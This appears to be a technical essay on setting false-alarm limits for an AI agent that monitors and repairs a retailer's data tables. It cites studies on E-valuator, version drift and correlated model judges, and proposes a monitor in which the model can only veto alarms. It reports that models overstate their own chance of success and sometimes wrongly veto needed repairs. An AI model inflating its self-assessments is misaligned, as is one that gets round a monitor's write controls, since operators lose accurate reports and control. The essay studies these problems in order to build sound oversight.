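In *E-valuator*, Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2026) describe a similar case in which a second model estimates whether an agent's run will succeed. It gives 99% of runs a 0.5% chance and the rest a 50% chance, and both estimates are correct. An operator who stops every run with an estimate of 1% or less will stop about half of the runs that would have succeeded, rather than the 1% they might expect, because about half of all successes come from the low-scoring group.

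A calibrated score can be useless for finding faulty tables. If 1% of tables are faulty, a model that scores every table 1% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish faulty tables from healthy ones. If a model instead scores every faulty table 60% and every healthy one 55%, it is badly calibrated, but a threshold of 58% flags every faulty table and no healthy ones.

To limit false alarms, the operator therefore needs to know only how the scores are distributed on healthy tables. Calibration matters when the operator decides whether to act by comparing the probability of a fault with the costs of acting and not acting, because that rule works only if the probability is accurate.

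### The confidence that models state

When asked how sure they are, language models usually give estimates that are too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three models attempted 100 programming tasks. A fresh instance of the same model then reviewed each result and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | Average estimate | Actual success |
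|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

Rescaling GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates to fit the observed success rates cut the average calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. Rescaling did not help separate good work from bad, because it keeps the estimates in the same order. A randomly chosen success outranked a randomly chosen failure only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than estimates made afterward, though the differences were within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible-looking result raises the reviewer's estimate.

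A newer model, tested on much harder problems, was even more overconfident but ranked the problems better. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra pick open conjectures in geometry that it rated as ones it could settle. On the 87 that qualified, it put its chance of success at 62% on average and solved 10%. It solved 4 of the 17 problems it had given at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

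The error in a model's stated confidence varies by model and by task, so an operator can't correct it by subtracting a fixed amount. In *ConfidenceBench*, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and measured the average squared gap between stated confidence and the outcome. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, at 0.103, about level with a human volunteer who had internet access and a minute per question. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random and always stating 25% confidence. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found models most overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on the easiest. In *Blind Spots* (2026), every model overestimated its success on tasks in a computer terminal, by 13 to 41 percentage points.

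Training can improve the scores, but perhaps not in the way a data agent needs. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) rewarded an agent for confidence that matched its results. The agent got better at recognising which tasks it would fail, but not at recognising which attempts at the same task would fail. The retailer would then know which tables are hard to repair, but not which repairs went wrong. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence. This predicted success better than methods based on the output, including on database tasks, but it requires access to the model's internals.

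These studies suggest that a score can rank cases usefully even if it is a poor estimate of probability, and a useful ranking is enough for a false-alarm limit. None of the studies asked models about faults in business data, where the errors could be larger or smaller.

### E-valuator

E-valuator turns any such ranking into an alarm with a stated false-alarm rate. Sadhuka and colleagues designed it to stop agents whose work is going wrong, so their false alarm is a flag on a run that would have succeeded. The method also works for monitoring if a run means one investigation of one table, with healthy tables in place of successes and faulty tables in place of failures. For the retailer, the steps would be:

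1. The operator collects runs on tables whose true state is known. After each step of a run, such as a database query, a model scores how likely a fault is.
2. The operator splits the runs at random into two halves.
3. On the first half, a simple classifier learns to estimate the probability of a fault from the scores so far. The operator converts this into an estimated density ratio, which measures how much more common such scores are on faulty tables than on healthy ones:

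   M = (odds of a fault given the scores) / (odds of a fault among all runs).

4. On the second half, the operator calculates M after every step of each healthy run and keeps the run's largest value. The largest value matters because the agent could raise an alarm at any step.
5. The operator sorts these n largest values from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest number for which

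   P(Binomial(n, 1 − α) ≥ k) ≤ δ.

6. In a new run, the agent raises an alarm as soon as M exceeds the threshold.

Here α is the permitted false-alarm rate per run, and δ is the risk that unrepresentative calibration runs let the true rate exceed α. With 1,000 healthy runs, α = 1% and δ = 5%, k is 996, so four healthy runs score above the threshold. A 1% rate would correspond to ten runs, and allowing only four provides a safety margin.

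This works because the threshold is too low only if at least k of the n calibration runs fell below the level that 99% of all healthy runs stay below. Each run falls below that level with a probability of at most 99%, so by the binomial formula the chance that at least k of them do is at most 5%. The false-alarm limit holds regardless of the quality of the scores or the classifier, but poor scores lead to missed faults.

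If M were the exact density ratio, Ville's inequality would give a threshold of 1/α without calibration. But M is only an estimate, and a randomised version of the Ville threshold exceeded its false-alarm limit on four of the six datasets that Sadhuka and colleagues tested. E-valuator stayed within every limit they tried on all six datasets, and no other method that stayed within the limit caught more failures. The table shows the results for a 40% limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several searches.

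| Method | Successful runs flagged | Failed runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score, cut off at 40% | 60% | 84% |
| Randomised Ville threshold | 41% | 84% |
| Binomial threshold on the raw score | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

The binomial threshold enforces the limit, and the density ratio is why E-valuator catches more failures. E-valuator also tends to catch them sooner. On the MATH dataset, with a limit of 30%, it stopped failing runs after 5.5 steps on average, while the other methods took at least 6.8.

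These results come from mathematics and question-answering, and the scores ranked a successful run above a failed one only 59% to 70% of the time. The limits in these examples are also thousands of times looser than the retailer needs. The guarantee still holds at a strict limit, but the share of faults caught could be very small.

### How many healthy runs a limit requires

If there are too few healthy runs, no threshold satisfies the binomial formula and the agent never raises an alarm. The minimum number is

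n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α).

The table uses 95% confidence (δ = 5%) and one run per table per hour.

| False-alarm rate per run | ARL | Healthy runs needed | Time to collect them from 500 tables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 hours | 299 | under 1 hour |
| 0.1% | 1,000 hours | 2,995 | 6 hours |
| 0.01% | 10,000 hours | 29,956 | 60 hours |
| 0.0001% | 1,000,000 hours | about 3 million | 250 days |

Training the classifier requires runs in addition to these. Even a low false-alarm rate per run may produce many false alarms per day if runs are frequent. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) sets a similar threshold at 0.1% per check and notes that, with a check every ten seconds, this means a false alarm about every three hours.

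The last column assumes that one threshold suits all 500 tables. A single table would take 3.4 years to provide 30,000 hourly runs. With a shared threshold, the false-alarm rate is an average across tables, so a few unusual tables could produce most of the false alarms. The ARL column also assumes that a run's risk doesn't depend on earlier runs. If each run has a 0.01% risk overall but false alarms can cluster, the guaranteed ARL is only about 5,000.

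With the minimum number of runs, the threshold is the highest value that any healthy run reached. The real false-alarm rate is then about a third of the limit on average, so the agent misses faults it could have caught. With about 47,400 runs, the operator could use the second-highest value instead.

A confidence of 95% also means that up to one calibration in 20 misses its target. An operator who recalibrates every month has up to a 46% chance of at least one miss in a year. In their experiments, Sadhuka and colleagues avoid relying on this confidence level by setting δ to a tenth of the limit and α to the rest. For a limit of 0.01%, this requires about 128,000 healthy runs.

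### Adding up evidence across runs

The agent needs far fewer healthy runs if it doesn't have to decide from a single run. Suppose the operator sets the model's threshold at a 1% false-alarm rate, which takes 299 healthy runs, and treats each flag as a failed check. An e-detector can then bet against the claim that at most 1% of runs produce a flag. The ticket from the payment example pays $20.80 for a flag and $0.80 otherwise. If the e-detector's threshold is 10,000, the result in *E-detectors* gives an ARL of at least 10,000 hours, provided the 1% rate is correct.

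The e-detector can raise an alarm after three flags close together, which takes about four hours if the model flags 80% of runs on a faulty table. With a false-alarm limit of 0.01% per run, a single run can raise the alarm, but its score has to pass a much higher threshold. If 30% of runs on faulty tables pass it, the average delay is 3.3 hours, and if only 5% do, it is 20 hours. The per-run threshold is the better choice for a fault that appears in only one run, such as a single bad file, because that fault will probably never produce three flags.

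A model that flags a harmless feature of a table as a fault will probably flag it again an hour later. Repeated flags shorten the e-detector's ARL, as late payment files did in the earlier example. In the worst case, the 1% of healthy runs that are flagged all come from five tables that the model flags every hour, and all five raise a false alarm within three hours.

Setting a separate threshold for each table would fix the worst case. This is feasible for a false-alarm rate of 1%, because collecting 299 hourly runs from one table takes less than two weeks, but it isn't feasible for 0.01%. At 95% confidence, an average of up to 25 of the 500 tables could still have a rate above 1%.

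### When the model changes

A threshold applies only to the model version and prompt it was fitted to. Guo (2026), in *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, had 20 models review the same scientific papers. The share of papers rated as acceptable fell by 52 percentage points between an earlier and a later version of Claude Opus, and by 53 between two Gemini versions. The two Opus versions still ranked papers similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on one set of 57 papers, but a threshold fitted to the earlier version would have been badly wrong for the later one. Stating the usual acceptance rate in the prompt didn't help.

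A safety margin is a poor remedy for version changes because nobody knows in advance which way the scores will move. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), some of the five version changes made essay scoring harsher and the others made it more lenient. Refitting the scores on a fixed set of items works better. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) reports that this reduced disagreement near the threshold to 19%, which is still high for an agent that deletes data.

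The operator also has to notice the change, since a provider may update a model without announcing it. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) keeps a fixed set of items with human scores and regularly has the current model rescore one. The items never change, so a lasting shift in the gap between the model's scores and the human scores must come from the model or its prompt. The method bets against the usual gap and raises an alarm when the evidence of a shift is strong enough. It detected a switch from Gemini 3.1 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash in all 60 runs. A common alternative repeats a significance test over a rolling window. On the same kind of stream, it raised false alarms in 75% of cases where nothing had changed.

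The retailer could do this with saved copies of tables whose condition is known. The checks have to be frequent, because a changed model may trigger a write before a check detects the change. It is safer to fix the model version where the provider allows it, and to withhold write access from any new version until the operator has set a new threshold. Guo counts five versions of Opus that Anthropic released between February and September 2026, so an operator who adopts every release would have to recalibrate often.

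### Seasons, tied scores and repeated questions

Calibration also assumes that future healthy runs resemble the ones the operator collected. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) calibrates alarms for robots on successful runs in much the same way, and the same condition applies. The retailer's 500 tables supply 30,000 runs in 60 hours, which is too short to include both a weekend and a normal working week, let alone a sale. If the real false-alarm rate is 0.01% on ordinary days and 1% on ten sale days a year, the sale days produce about 1,200 false alarms and the other 355 days about 430. Spreading the calibration runs over a year helps control the average rate, but a separate threshold for sale days is better because it also limits the cluster of false alarms on those days.

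*Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (2026) offers a more flexible method that gives past scores different weights when evaluating a new one. But its proof still requires exchangeable scores, which seasonal data don't provide.

Models also use only a few of the scores available to them. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that three values made up 78% to 92% of each model's answers on a scale from 0 to 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly 100 for 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those. If a model gives the top score to one healthy table in 500, any threshold that still raises alarms has a false-alarm rate of at least 0.2%, so it can't meet a limit of 0.01%. E-valuator flags only values strictly above its threshold, so ties don't push it over its false-alarm limit, but they can leave it unable to detect anything.

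In Dai and Wang's tests, a scale from 0 to 20 made every model's confidence more informative, but it leaves even fewer places to set a strict threshold. *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* (2026) instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to the digits it could output. This produced at least 630 distinct scores, compared with at most 12 from the stated numbers alone. These probabilities aren't available for many commercial models.

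An operator might also ask several models and act only if they all agree. This helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) provided about as much evidence as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items, while independent errors would have produced less than one such item. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten models provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones.

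Suppose two models each flag 10% of healthy tables. If their errors were independent, both would flag the same healthy table 1% of the time. With the average correlation among the nine models, the figure is about 4.5%. Asking one model the same question twice probably helps even less than adding a second model. The operator can avoid relying on independence by calibrating the panel's joint answer as a single score.

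### Faults among the healthy runs

The calibration runs have to come from healthy tables, but the retailer can't be sure which tables are healthy. If each table develops a fault once in 20,000 hours, about 1.5 faults will begin during 30,000 runs, and each may affect several runs before anyone notices.

*Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that hidden faults in the reference data usually make a detector too cautious. Faulty tables tend to get high scores, which push the threshold up. The effect is severe when the operator has only the minimum number of runs, because the highest score then sets the threshold. One obvious fault among 30,000 runs could stop the agent from detecting any less obvious fault.

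Discarding the highest scores as probable faults raises the false-alarm rate if some of them came from healthy tables. If the operator drops the top five of 30,000 runs and all five were healthy, the next-highest score becomes the threshold, and the real rate is about 0.02% instead of the permitted 0.01%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having a person examine a limited number of the highest-scoring cases, perhaps 50, and remove only confirmed faults. In their experiments, this recovered much of the lost detection power without raising the false-alarm rate above its limit.

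### Letting the model write the rules

Many of these problems disappear if the model writes a detection rule instead of scoring the data itself. A rule might flag a product whose current value is at least 35 and at least five standard deviations above its average. An ordinary program applies the rule, so the result doesn't change when the provider updates the model.

*LLM-Assisted Logic Rule Learning* (Zhang and Jain, 2026) describes such a system, which Amazon uses to check stock levels. Several language models label charts of past data, then a model writes rules and revises them based on their errors. The test covered 10,000 products, 892 of which had anomalies. The false-alarm rates in this table are derived from the paper's reported precision and recall.

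| Method | Anomalies found | Normal products flagged | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, reading every chart | 95% | 0.3% | 5 hours |
| Rules written by a model | 91% | 0.7% | 4 seconds |
| Amazon's earlier statistical method | 84% | 2.1% | 21 minutes |

The comparison favours Claude Sonnet 4, because language models also produced the labels, which experts then reviewed. A label counted only if all the models agreed, so the hardest cases were probably left out and the real false-alarm rates may be higher.

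A rate of 0.7% would give the retailer about 80 false alarms a day. But Zhang and Jain's system tuned the rules to balance precision and recall, not to meet a false-alarm limit. The rules run fast enough to make a much stricter limit practical. At four seconds per 10,000 checks, the retailer could replay a rule on a full year of data from all 500 tables in about half an hour, while the same replay with Claude Sonnet 4 would take about three months. A year of data includes sales and holidays, and the operator can raise the rule's cutoffs until false alarms are rare enough.

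The operator must then test the final rule on data that wasn't used to write or tune it, as with any pattern chosen after looking at the data. Rules also miss faults that nobody thought of, and they can't look up whether a sale began this morning.

### A model that can only veto

A model can use outside information without calibration if it may only veto alarms raised by a statistical monitor, such as a CUSUM or an e-detector with an ARL of 10,000. After an alarm, the model checks the sales calendar, the import log and related tables, then allows or blocks the write.

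The proof that this can't make false writes come sooner is short. Let T be the check at which the monitor raises its first alarm, and W the check at which the first write happens. The model can block a write but can't start one, so W is at least T in every possible history. When nothing has changed, it follows that

E∞[W] ≥ E∞[T] = ARL.

Similarly, P∞(W ≤ n) ≤ P∞(T ≤ n) for every n, so a limit on the probability of a false alarm, whether within a window or ever, also applies to false writes. The proof requires no assumptions about the model, so the guarantee holds even if the model is overconfident, changes without notice or approves every alarm, provided the monitor's own guarantee holds.

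The software must prevent the model from writing without an alarm and from changing the monitor's data, baseline or threshold. An instruction in the prompt doesn't ensure either condition, so a separate program should hold the write permission. CALM, Devireddy and Huang's system, doesn't meet these conditions because both of its model's possible answers lead to write actions.

| | Model scores the data | Model writes rules | Model can only veto |
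|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy runs for an ARL of 10,000 | about 30,000, scored by the model | about 30,000, replayed by a program | none beyond what the monitor needs |
| After a model update | recalibrate | no change | guarantee still holds, but vetoes may differ |
| Model calls a year for 500 tables | 4.4 million | few | about 660, plus one per legitimate change |

The 660 calls cover the 440 false alarms and 220 faults the retailer would expect in a year. One code review in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments cost 23 cents. At that price, the calls would cost about $150, compared with $1 million for scoring every table every hour.

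How much the veto improves on the guarantee depends on the model. If the monitor restarts after each veto and the model approves each false alarm independently with probability c, the average time to a false write is ARL/c. Claude Code approved 11% of false alarms on healthy networks with clear tickets, which gives about 91,000 hours. With the vaguest tickets it approved 74%, which gives about 13,500 hours.

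A model that can veto alarms sometimes blocks a necessary repair. After a shift of one standard deviation, the monitor takes about 15 hours to raise an alarm, and another 15 to raise the next if the model vetoes the first. If the model vetoes each true alarm independently with probability v, the average extra delay is 15 × v / (1 − v) hours, which is less than an hour at 5% and about six hours at 30%.

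Raising the monitor's threshold until its ARL is 91,000 hours would add about 4.4 hours to the delay. The model's veto is therefore faster only if it blocks fewer than about 23% of true alarms. The effect of a higher threshold doesn't depend on the model's behaviour. But a model with access to the price list can often distinguish a fault from a price rise, which a threshold can't do.

Wrong vetoes are unlikely to be independent, because a model that misreads a table once may misread it every time and leave the fault in place indefinitely. Instructions can also change how a model rates work. When Kaddour and colleagues asked reviewers to look for bugs, the share of failed work rated at least 70% likely to be correct fell from 72% to 45%. For GPT-5.2-Codex, though, the request lowered confidence in good work by just as much. In a data agent, a similar request could produce more correct vetoes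 and more wrong ones.

Vetoes can also push the false discovery rate above its limit. Suppose the monitor declares 20 tables faulty and is wrong about one, so 5% of its declarations are false. If the model vetoes 15 of the correct declarations but not the false one, five declarations remain and 20% of them are false. The number of false writes hasn't increased, so an operator who uses vetoes should limit that number instead of the false share.

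The operator can catch wrong vetoes the same way as failed repairs, by sending a table to a person if it raises another alarm within 30 checks of a veto. If all 500 tables were healthy, this would happen by chance roughly once a year. If the model wrongly vetoed repairs for 5% of the retailer's 220 faults a year, it would block about 11 repairs, and most of those tables would soon raise a second alarm. Tables with legitimate changes would also raise further alarms until someone approves a new baseline.
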